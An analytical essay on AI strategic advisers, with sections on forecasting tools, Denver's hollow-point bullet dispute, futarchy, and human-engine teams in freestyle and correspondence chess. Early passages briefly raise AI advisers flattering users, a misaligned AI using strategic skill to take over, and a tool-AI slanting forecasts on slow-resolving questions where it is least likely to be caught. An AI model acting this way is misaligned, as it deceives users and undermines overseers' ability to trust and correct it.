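AI forecasters now beat prediction markets by wide margins, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But Forethought acknowledges that base rates (how often similar things have happened before) help least with some of the most important questions. Nobody has a base rate for how governments behave when AI does most AI research. Forethought replies that a tool can learn which kinds of question it handles well and warn users about the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests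 that trust earned on checkable questions could extend to harder ones. A good record is some evidence of sound reasoning, but thousands of correct forecasts about elections and prices would be little evidence that a tool can predict what happens in a situation that has never occurred.

A commenter told Gooen that people may not trust advice enough to act on it if they cannot test it. Gooen replied that they should be equally suspicious of most human advisers, and predicted that the best AIs would get mediocre results on tests of their advice while most prominent people would refuse to be tested. This is a fair answer to people who think human advice is safer, but it does not solve the problem of getting people to use the advice. Gooen agrees that leaders often ignore good forecasts already. In Gans's model, an adviser whom managers rarely follow adds little, however accurate it is. Forethought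 expects each tool to need someone inside an organisation willing to risk their reputation on it.

Users may also trust the advice too much. Goldhaber assumes the advisers will give good answers, but lists the difficulty of confirming this as one reason for doubt. An adviser might flatter its user, and an AI company has an incentive to train its models not to raise concerns about AI development. Goldhaber's follow-up proposes testing whether AIs show the reasoning habits of a trustworthy adviser. Such tests could catch flattery, since a tester can pose as two users with opposite opinions and ask the AI the same question. A bias shared by every AI company's models would be harder to detect, because there would be no unbiased model for comparison.

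Better strategic advice would also help people with bad aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "super-strategy", in which AI helps someone seeking power to play opponents off against one another, exploit loopholes and find material for blackmail. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest users will have the best forecasts. Forethought therefore wants wide access to its tools. It considers them beneficial on balance, but says this judgment is worth revisiting. Wide access would stop one group from having the only good strategic advice, but it would not help much where attack is easier than defence.

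Dai himself warns that if AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, better strategy will make it easier for them to take over. Several commenters expect strategic ability to rise with general ability whatever anyone does, which would weaken both the case against working on it and the case for a special effort. Another commenter asked Goldhaber whether anyone can improve AI judgment where data are scarce without making AI more capable in general. AIs need far more data than people do to learn, so they lag in fields where there is little of it. If the remedy is to make them learn from less data, they will also get better at many other things, perhaps before anyone is ready.

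### Tools for human strategists, or AI strategists

One commenter would avoid much of this danger by building tools that make groups of people better at strategy, instead of AIs that are good strategists themselves. Another would have AI settle questions of fact with more authority than universities do, but otherwise stay passive. Gooen partly agrees, arguing that an AI intellectual doesn't need to be fast or cheap, or to have the power to act on its conclusions.

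The main argument on the other side is speed. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a talk from October 2025, asks whether anyone can build tools for human reasoning in time for them to matter. Redwood Research expects that refusing to defer to AIs will become less practical as they improve. Tools for people also don't improve the choices that AIs make on their own. For example, an AI that runs a research programme has to decide which experiments are too risky, and Dai's proposal would improve that decision while a forecasting tool for ministers would not.

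The two approaches overlap in practice. Forethought's forecasting tool chooses which precise questions to answer, and its ideal adviser gives the chief executive most of the options. Restricting AI to a tool limits what a misaligned system can do directly. But such a system could still slant its forecasts, and it would be least likely to be caught on questions that take years to resolve.

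## The Denver police bullet dispute: experts judged facts, officials judged values

Psychologists were separating facts from values in policy disputes long before AI could supply the facts. Their best-known case began in 1974, when the Denver police department decided to change its handgun ammunition. The police said the usual round-nosed bullets too often left a person able to fire back. Their chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which were supposed to flatten on impact, stop people more reliably and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), minority groups and others replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. A draft law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them.

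Other cities had the same argument, sometimes after police had already changed bullets. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Police in 8 U.S. states use dum dum bullets*, the ACLU complained that departments in at least eight states were switching to hollow-nosed bullets without public knowledge. Denver did hold public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

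Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and Leonard Adelman thought the hearings mixed up a question of value, what a police bullet should accomplish, with a question of fact, how a particular bullet behaves. Because everyone argued for or against specific bullets, officials were acting as amateur ballistics experts and the experts as amateur policymakers. "Science, Values, and Human Judgment" (*Science*, 1976) describes Hammond and Adelman's attempt to separate the two questions. The psychologist Robyn Dawes retold the case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), as did Dhami and Mumpower in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (2018).

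### How the city chose a bullet

Hammond and Adelman first identified three qualities that mattered to the policymakers: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each quality. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each quality when combining the ratings, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally.

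The bullet chosen with the formula stopped people more effectively than the one Denver was using and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

Three invented bullets show how the method works. Each has a score out of 100 for each quality, and higher is always better, so a bullet that rarely causes serious injury scores high on avoiding injury. The formula is:

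total = weight on stopping × stopping score + weight on injury × injury score + weight on bystanders × bystander score

| Invented bullet | Stopping | Avoiding injury | Sparing bystanders | Total with weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Total with weights ½, ¼, ¼ | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50.0 | 60.0 | **78.0** |
| B | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63.3 | **65.0** | 68.0 |
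| C | 40 | 80 | 80 | **66.7** | 60.0 | 48.0 |

The experts' scores stay the same, but the best bullet depends on the weight given to stopping. C ranks first if that weight is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and A if it is above 0.6. Two people who disagree about the bullets can therefore find out whether they disagree about a score or a weight. A ballistics test might settle a disagreement about a score, but it cannot settle one about a weight.

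Even equal weights are a value judgment. In the experts' ratings, serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depended heavily on how deep a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depended more on the width of the entry wound. Giving each of the three qualities a third of the weight therefore put about two thirds on avoiding harm and one third on stopping. If the policymakers had listed harm as a single quality, equal weights would have given stopping half. In the invented example, that change alone changes the choice from C to B.

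So the officials in Denver made only some of the value judgments, because they chose the qualities but the researchers proposed the weights. The parties could accept the result partly because the new bullet was better than the old one on all three qualities, so it would have won under any weights. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on stopping or harm and no better on the other. The experts' ratings ruled these out without any agreement on weights. In the same way, a fourth invented bullet with scores of 60, 50 and 50 would lose to B under any weights.

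Many strategic choices have no such option that is better on every count. The six-month halt in AI training, for example, would lower the risk of an accident but delay medical research. If the officials cannot agree on how much weight to give each, using equal weights would settle the choice without their judgment.

Police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, handled the same dispute without separating questions of fact from questions of value. After the state's civil liberties union objected to hollow-point bullets, the chief suspended them and appointed a task force from within the department. Its report, Albuquerque Police Department (1976), recommended hollow-points for every officer and required a bullet to have stopping power, penetrate properly, and slow down after contact to protect bystanders. The severity of the injury to the person shot was not a requirement, so in effect it had a weight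 of zero. The report played down injury on the factual ground that doctors with long autopsy experience could hardly tell hollow-point wounds from others. But the same department judged the facts, chose the requirements and made the recommendation, so critics had no separate set of weights to challenge.

The Albuquerque report also mentions that Denver police officers had sued their chief for not supplying hollow-point bullets and other protective equipment. The suit may have come before the city adopted its new bullet. Either way, the city's acceptance of a bullet shows that the method led to an agreement, but not that the bullet was the best one.

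### Why a formula did the combining

In Denver, a formula rather than a person combined the ratings and the weights into a recommendation. Dawes thought this was right, because people are good at choosing which information matters and at judging each piece, but bad at putting the pieces together.

In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived. But a statistical model that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival, which shows that the doctors had recorded useful information but combined it poorly in their overall ratings.

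Dawes found something similar in admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate programme in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings of just 23 students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that put test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college on a common scale and weighted them equally reached 0.48. Weights fitted to half the students reached only 0.38 when Dawes tested them on the other half, perhaps because there were too few students to estimate good weights.

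In all five sets of predictions, equal weights beat the average human judge. Even random weights matched or beat the average judge, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. This suggests that exact weights often matter less than applying the same weights to every case. Weights can still change the ranking in the example of the three bullets, because bullets that stop people better may also do more harm. Test scores and grades, by contrast, tend to rise together, so most weightings rank students similarly.

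People also disagree more than they need to when they combine information in their heads. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments in which two people who gave evidence different weights had to agree on answers to a series of problems. Their weights became more similar, but they kept disagreeing because each applied the new weights inconsistently. Ministers with the same priorities could likewise argue over a halt in AI training. Hammond and a colleague built a computer program, POLICY, that let people see and change their weights and see how the changes affected a disagreement.

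This is a problem for any plan in which AI supplies forecasts and cost estimates and a minister weighs them unaided. The minister may be entitled to set the weights, but that doesn't justify applying them by intuition. The minister could state the weights, let a formula apply them, and question a weight if the result seemed wrong. Intuition can still be a useful input. Dhami and Mumpower cite a study of five forecasting tasks in which a model that combined managers' intuition with statistical analysis repeatedly beat either alone.

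Dawes's evidence is a limited guide to strategy because the studies compared predictions with measurable outcomes, such as survival times or grades. No such measure exists for how well a formula combines values, so nobody can show that the Denver formula weighed them more accurately than a councillor would have. Dawes was willing to use formulas even without a measurable outcome, because he thought people at least know which qualities are desirable. Such a formula is consistent and lets critics see how it produces its answers, but it may make the same mistake every time.

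The simple formulas also work best when more of each quality is always better, or always worse. A longer halt might reduce the risk from AI for a while and then increase it as less careful rivals caught up. A formula that gave every extra month the same credit would not reflect this change. No formula can choose an option that nobody has entered. The Albuquerque report recommended quarterly firearms training under stressful conditions, which might protect bystanders as much as a change of bullet.

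Dawes thought the expert's special contribution was knowing what to look for. In his chess example, a grandmaster considers no more moves than a weaker expert does, but knows which ones to look at. That advantage did not keep grandmasters ahead of engines for long, and an AI today could easily suggest the three qualities to judge in a police bullet. Nobody can yet test whether its list would be better than the policymakers', and the same is true of other questions of framing.

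### Where facts and values mix

According to Dhami and Mumpower, Adelman later concluded from the dispute that policymakers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones. Agrawal and colleagues separate prediction from judgment in a similar way in their model. But the philosopher Richard Rudner had already argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave value judgments to others.

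Rudner argues that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

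Suppose an expert has to tell Denver whether a bullet is safe for bystanders, and wrongly calling it safe would be nine times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe. If p is the probability that it is safe, the expected harm from each answer is:

calling it safe: 9 × (1 − p)

calling it unsafe: 1 × p

If wrongly calling the bullet safe is nine times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, then calling it safe does less expected harm only when the probability that it is safe is above 0.9. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. An expert who is 80 percent sure the bullet is safe should therefore call it unsafe in the first case and safe in the second, although the evidence is the same. The nine-to-one ratio is a value judgment, and an official who hears only "unsafe" may not know that the expert has made it.

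The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The expert would tell the city that the bullet is 80 percent likely to be safe, and the city would apply its own threshold. People facing different stakes could also all use the same report.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 80 percent, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 80 percent, which again means deciding that the evidence is good enough. He is right that an expert has to stop investigating and settle on a figure, but much less depends on that choice. If the expert thinks the figure could be anywhere from 75 to 85 percent, they can report that range, and a city with a threshold of 90 percent would reject the bullet whichever figure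 in the range was correct.

A harder problem is that experts must decide which wounds count as serious, and how to classify doubtful ones, before they can estimate the chance of serious injury. The more doubtful wounds they count as serious, the more dangerous a bullet looks. They could report each doubt separately, but a large study involves too many small decisions for officials to review. Officials can at least set the general rule, such as counting doubtful wounds as serious, and ask for the results under the opposite rule as well.

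Using probabilities therefore separates facts from values much better, but not completely. Hammond continued to defend the separation. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, which he wrote with two co-authors, blames the separation's failure on people who do not handle uncertainty explicitly, and says this wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

Forecasts about AI policy have the same problem, but scoring helps. A forecaster who exaggerates every risk out of caution will lose points when the predicted accidents don't happen. For a catastrophe expected once in a century, however, there would be too few outcomes to reveal the exaggeration.

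### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government, called futarchy, that would build this division into its institutions. Voters would elect representatives to define a numerical measure of national welfare, perhaps combining income, health and leisure. Betting markets would then predict how each proposed policy would affect that measure.

For each policy, traders would predict future welfare in two markets, one for if the government adopted the policy and one for if it did not. Once the government decided, the market for the rejected option would cancel its trades and refund the money. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100, and traders predict 62 with a six-month halt in AI training and 60 without one. The government would order the halt. As in Denver, a rule would combine the judgments of fact and value, and anyone who disliked the result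 would have to dispute the welfare measure or bet against the prediction.

The main objection is that no measure can capture everything people value. Denver's policymakers could not agree on weights for three qualities of a bullet, and a welfare measure would need weights for everything a government affects. A majority could impose the weights by vote, but anything left out of the measure would then count for nothing. If the measure omitted privacy, for example, the markets would favour any surveillance programme that raised income even slightly. Representatives could correct the measure, but only once they had noticed the problem. AI forecasters could make the bets more accurate, but that would not fix the omission and might cause the neglected harm more efficiently.

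The markets could also mislead a government whose measure was perfect, because they predict what will happen *if* it adopts a policy, which may differ from what the policy causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is either dangerous or fairly safe. A halt would raise welfare from 40 to 50 in the dangerous case and from 80 to 82 in the safe one, so it is better either way. But traders expect the government to order a halt mainly if it has secret evidence of danger. They think AI is 90 percent likely to be dangerous if there is a halt, and 10 percent likely if there is not. Their predictions are:

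with a halt: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 82 = 53.2

without a halt: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 80 = 76

A government that followed these prices would reject a policy that helps in both cases, even though the traders had made no mistake, since a halt really would be bad news about AI. To avoid this, the government could publish its evidence before trading begins and commit to following the prices, so that its decision would reveal nothing new to the traders. Publishing the evidence would be difficult if it concerned an exploitable weakness in an AI system.

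## Freestyle chess, 1998 to 2017

In chess, a win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, so players can judge a method without first agreeing on how to weight the outcomes. A tournament open to both centaurs and engines can therefore measure what the human adds.

The idea of humans and machines playing as partners instead of opponents came from Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 while he was world champion. Kasparov (2010) recalls the idea in an essay for the *New York Review of Books*. He tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, as *The Rise and Fall* recounts, and León hosted more such contests until 2002. Since both players had a computer, these matches compared one partnership with another and could not show whether a partnership was better than an engine on its own.

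That comparison became possible in 2005, when the website Playchess held what it called a freestyle tournament. Chess sites normally try to stop players from consulting engines, but Playchess let anyone enter in a team with other people or computers, according to The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). A sponsor from Abu Dhabi paid for eight such events between 2005 and 2008. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

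### Two amateurs with three computers

Several grandmasters entered the first event with computers. Two Hydra machines, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, also entered. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both were eliminated before the quarter-finals. When four competitors were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

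Four days later, an unknown team called ZackS won the tournament. It consisted of Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were about 1,000 points stronger. Chess ratings predict results with this formula, where D is how many points higher the opponent is rated:

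expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With D at 1,000, the expected score is 0.003, or about one point in 300 games. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the pair. He denied it and joked that even help from the devil would probably have been within the rules.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer moves to consider, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each of them then investigated different moves, and they compared the results between engines before choosing. In the game that decided the final, they switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. After 15 moves they had more time on the clock than they had started with. Later in the game, almost every engine preferred a pawn move, but they moved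 their queen because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his own. They won, but that does not prove the queen move was better.

Kasparov concluded that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. His conclusion became the best-known lesson of freestyle chess, and Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reprints the passage.

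The tournament shows that a partnership could succeed without a grandmaster, but it is weaker evidence that ZackS won because of its process. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws. Suppose it was the slightly weaker side, with a 15 percent chance of winning each game, 60 percent of drawing and 25 percent of losing. It would still have won a four-game match outright about 23 percent of the time. ZackS also had its own opening preparation and choice of engines, and nobody entered the same three computers without the two men for comparison. ChessBase reported that Cramton reached the final of the eighth event in 2008, so the earlier win was probably not all luck.

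Engines playing alone sometimes did very well in the later events. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control came first among 112 participants in the main stage of the sixth event, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007). A team led by the programmer Vasik Rajlich won the ten-player final, where Mission Control came sixth, according to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, later wrote that centaurs had a bigger advantage in events where everyone plays everyone, because they could prepare for each opponent. In open events, they learned whom they would play only shortly before the game.

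### What the humans did

By 2014 Nickel was directing freestyle tournaments himself. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists ways a human could still help an engine. Humans chose the openings, decided how much time to spend on each move, compared engines, explored critical lines more deeply, and chose between moves the engines rated as equal.

Humans could exploit an engine's predictability in the opening. An engine playing alone starts from an opening book, a file of prepared moves, and may go into the same bad position again. Alvin Alcala, an engineer from the Philippines, noticed that an engine called Akhtar had lost with the French Defence opening. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) includes the game in which Alcala steered Akhtar into a similar position, which he chose because engines tended to misjudge its blocked pawns. He won with the same plan that had beaten Akhtar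 the first time.

Managing the clock was less clearly an advantage. A centaur could spend more time on a difficult position, but it also lost time operating the computers. An engine playing alone did not lose time this way, and it kept analysing while its opponent was thinking.

Comparing engines helped when they had different strengths. Participants in 2014 typically valued Stockfish for how far ahead it calculated, Houdini for its balanced judgment and Komodo for its knowledge of endgames. Between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka was much stronger than the other engines, players paid less attention to such comparisons.

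The human most needed to recognize a machine's mistakes when choosing between moves that the engines rated as equal. In one game from 2014, Erdogan Günes could either exchange pieces and reach a level endgame, or check with his queen and continue his attack. Several engines rated both moves as about equal. Günes trusted them and exchanged, missing a win that depended on sacrificing a rook for an advantage about ten moves later.

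In tests after the game, Houdini took 80 minutes to favour the check and Stockfish took three. But when someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his move, so he could have found the win if he had known which moves to enter. His opponent, who saw Komodo analysing the check, did notice how strong it was. Knowing which moves to give an engine is close to the skill Dawes had credited to grandmasters, knowing which moves to look at.

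### Regan's comparison of moves

Results depend on luck and on the opponent, so Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared the quality of the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) covers 850 performances in the eight freestyle events and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance contained at least 100 moves. Regan used Stockfish to analyse them all and scored them on two main measures. Move-matching is the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. Average error is how many pawns worse the moves were, on average, than Stockfish's choice, according to Stockfish's evaluation.

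Freestyle teams took 42 of the top 50 places for move-matching, when 25 would have been an equal share. They did slightly worse than the engines on average error. Regan attributes this to one series of engine tests, which had much lower errors than the other computer events. The engines in those tests had two hours for their first 40 moves, longer than most freestyle teams had, so extra thinking time may explain part of the result.

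The two measures can disagree. In an invented example of 100 moves, a freestyle team matches Stockfish 70 times and loses an average of 0.2 pawns on the other 30, for a total of 6 pawns. An engine matches Stockfish 60 times but loses an average of 0.1 pawns on the other 40, for a total of 4 pawns.

team's average error: (30 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.06 pawns

engine's average error: (40 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.04 pawns

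The team matches more moves but the engine has the lower error, because matching counts a harmless difference the same as a blunder. This may be what happened in freestyle. A team that usually plays the move its engines agree on will often match another engine, but one human slip can add several pawns to its error.

Neither measure can detect a move that is better than Stockfish's own. Regan rarely ran Stockfish for more than 20 seconds per move, much less time than the players had. He compares this to a net that lets most of the particles in the water through but can still show where there are more of them. That is reasonable if Stockfish misjudges both groups' moves equally often. Regan had also worried that his earlier study favoured freestyle teams, because it used a version of Rybka to judge their moves and many of the teams had used earlier versions. Switching to Stockfish removed that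 problem.

In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen relied on Regan's data to claim that human-machine pairs had played a striking share of the most accurate games in history. Regan says that lists like the ones Cowen had seen contain fewer games between engines. In the fuller comparison, the claim holds for move-matching but not for average error.

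### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

Engines had improved a great deal by the time of the Freestyle Battle, which began in February 2014. Its 30 participants all played one another, with 90 minutes each per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, each participant could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a lead of 53.5 points to 42.5.

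That is a score of 55.7 percent. Turning the rating formula round gives the size of the advantage:

400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 rating points

By comparison, some of the grandmasters in 2005 were 1,000 points above the amateurs who won. The lead of 40 points could also be luck. Given how much the 96 results varied, the standard error of the score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is:

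0.305 / √96 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The centaurs scored 5.7 points above an even score, or about 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. A range of two standard errors either way runs from no advantage to one of about 85 rating points.

The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. Of their 24 wins, 20 came with White, and they scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black. At those rates, an equal split of colours would have given them a score of 54.4 percent, which reduces the advantage to about 30 rating points. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' strength lay mainly in exploiting a good opening, and that their advantage almost vanished without one.

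His figures also show which engines they were beating.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaurs won | Drawn | Centaurs lost | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two participants ran on computers with 16 or 20 processor cores, while most competitors used four or six. The centaurs only broke even against it. Thirty games are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a faster computer could make up for the lack of a human.

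The tournament ended in April. A team called Intagrand won with 20.5 points out of 29, one point ahead of Alcala, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Intagrand had four members, including a specialist in opening books, while Alcala played alone with rented computers. Ang took Alcala's success as a sign that "Man + Machine will still beat Machine anytime", though perhaps not for much longer. But 25 of the 30 participants played always or mainly as centaurs, so a centaur would probably have won even if humans had added nothing.

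Some of the humans hurt their side's results. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Juan Molina, who took part, identifies five games in which a mistake clearly changed the result. Three of those mistakes were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves. When he corrected these five results and left out ten more doubtful games, the top two were no longer far ahead of the rest.

### A negligible edge in 2017

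In 2017, the same website held another tournament with $20,000 in prizes, the Ultimate Challenge. Molina took part again and posted his own performance ratings under the name Ozymandias. They appear in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, and they leave out disconnections and correct for most mouse slips. After 20 rounds, the top five among regular participants were:

| Player | Listed as | Performance rating | Points | Games drawn |
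|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 2600 | 11.5 of 20 | 85% |
| Soloman | Engine | 2594 | 11.5 of 20 | 85% |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 2589 | 11 of 20 | 90% |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 2588 | 11 of 20 | 90% |
| Regina_H.Milch | Centaur | 2587 | 10.5 of 19 | 89.5% |

Only 13 rating points separate first from fifth, far too few to show whether engines or centaurs were better. The labels may also contain mistakes, since Molina found eight games in which the website had recorded the wrong playing mode.

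Soloman tied for first on points, apparently by letting Stockfish or a similar engine play. But Ozymandias ranked Soloman only 17th on performance after all the games, and attributed the high finish largely to luck. Zor was also lucky, at least early on, when two much weaker opponents lost to it by playing the same opening moves. A tie-break decided third place.

Two centaurs had performed best in that later assessment, but Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, called the gap between them and the best engines "negligible" and said that centaur play had become more a matter of style than strength. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained an opening book called Cerebellum, agreed that there was little left for a human to do. He said most wins came from errors in opening books or from games against weak opponents, and that some of the weakest players were centaurs. Jef Kaan, another participant, still thought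 he played better than an engine. When several moves were about equal, he sometimes picked an aggressive one on a hunch that it would lead to an attack.

With so many draws, a small centaur advantage would be hard to detect. If centaurs drew 90 percent of their games with engines, won 6 percent and lost 4 percent, they would score 51 percent, an advantage of about 7 rating points. That advantage would reach two standard errors only after about 1,000 games between centaurs and engines. The whole tournament had 781 games, many of them between two engines or two centaurs.

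The draws also make it harder to say why the human edge shrank. One explanation is that people no longer had any chess knowledge that the engines lacked. Another is that a game between two strong engines with good opening books is nearly always a draw, which leaves even a brilliant human partner little to improve. Draws also came to dominate correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Business and politics don't limit the value of better play in this way, because a company that avoids every mistake can still lose to a rival with a better product.

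### Will other work follow chess?

Cowen made freestyle chess a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. According to Commoncog's summary of the book, Cowen thought the best human-machine teams beat the best programs, just as the programs beat grandmasters. The people on those teams needed to trust the machine, take in a lot of information and weigh different engines' judgments. Cowen added that the machine did better alone than with an operator who was not skilled enough.

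Cowen soon had doubts about how long this would last. In a November 2013 post on *Marginal Revolution*, he wrote that the turning point might be approaching. *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes the part about time. Cowen said that humans had not helped for some time in games lasting a minute or less. In 90-minute games, the best teams had been ahead around 2008, but perhaps no longer were. Some commentators thought that humans still helped when they had a day for each move. So a person's usefulness to an engine could depend on how long they had to think.

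Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, thought Cowen and others had been "very irresponsible" to encourage people to feel safe about their jobs. In comments reposted by avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern argues that engines were obviously going to keep improving until the human became a liability. Gwern estimates that centaurs were best for barely a decade in chess and a year at most in Go, which computers took longer to master. In a passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, Gwern calls a machine "superhuman" when it beats the best human but a human can still improve on its work, and "ultrahuman" when no human can.

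The tournaments roughly support the estimate for chess. In 2003 Kasparov was still drawing matches with programs on ordinary commercial hardware, and since the best humans were as good as engines, it is unsurprising that they could help one. The inconclusive result came 11 years later, in 2014, and the negligible edge 14 years later, in 2017. The estimate for Go is closer to a guess. It starts from AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol but lost one game because it misjudged a position. Gwern supposes that a top player might have caught such a mistake, and that such help stopped being useful when a stronger version called Master appeared. Gwern mentions no games between Go centaurs and engines.

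A reader objected that nobody can generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess when they liked the lesson. This is a fair answer to anyone who used freestyle chess to argue that humans would always have a place beside the machine. It does not show that humans will become a liability in other work within ten years, because the reader's objection applies to that forecast too.

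Some writers still use chess to predict how people will work with AI. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* predicts that doctors, lawyers and engineers will become much better at their jobs by consulting AI. That would be augmentation but not necessarily synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, warn against confusing the two. They classified 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that collaboration between humans and AI was one of the less explored topics.

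Freestyle chess also leaves out much of what a strategic adviser does. The rules fix the question and the value of each result, so the human doesn't have to frame the problem or weigh values. The human mainly contributed integration, combining the suggestions of several engines into one move. The result of every game helped measure how well this worked. Stephen could try out an opening hundreds of times before relying on it, and programmers could use thousands of games to build engines and opening books that made his contribution unnecessary.

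A recommendation on a six-month halt in AI training gets no such score, so any human advantage in integration may last longer than it did in chess. Gwern's argument applies more directly to the forecasts, because events will eventually show whether a human's adjustments made them better or worse.

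## Correspondence chess with engines, up to 2026

Freestyle players had about 90 minutes for a game, and some commentators thought humans would stay useful for longer if they had days for each move. Correspondence chess, once played by post, gives them that time and is the longest-running centaur competition still active. Under the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF (2026), each player normally has 50 days for every ten moves. Players may consult engines, books, databases of old games and tablebases, which give the correct result for any position with up to seven pieces. In individual events they may not discuss a game in progress with anyone else, and they "must decide their own moves".

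A player who submitted the engine's first choice every time would be hard to catch. But the rule doesn't allow an engine to play openly on its own, so official games compare one human-engine partnership with another, as Kasparov's matches in León did. The federation expects players to understand their positions. If officials have to settle an unfinished game, a player who claims a win must normally explain how they would win, and an engine's score is not enough.

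### What Jon Edwards added

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd world championship in October 2022 after more than two years of play. He had two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) he denies that the best computers simply prevailed. He says he chose the openings, made the long-term plans and decided which of the engines' rejected moves deserved another look.

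An older win, described in Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), shows what he means. In a position from a well-known opening book, the engines of the time recommended castling. Castling would have led to an endgame in which Edwards had an extra pawn but each side had a single bishop, moving on squares of opposite colours. The extra pawn would have been worthless, because the defender could have blocked it on squares that Edwards's bishop could never attack. Edwards instead moved a rook and reached an endgame in which each side had a rook and a bishop. He had worked out that this endgame was winning, although the win lay too many moves ahead for the engines to find.

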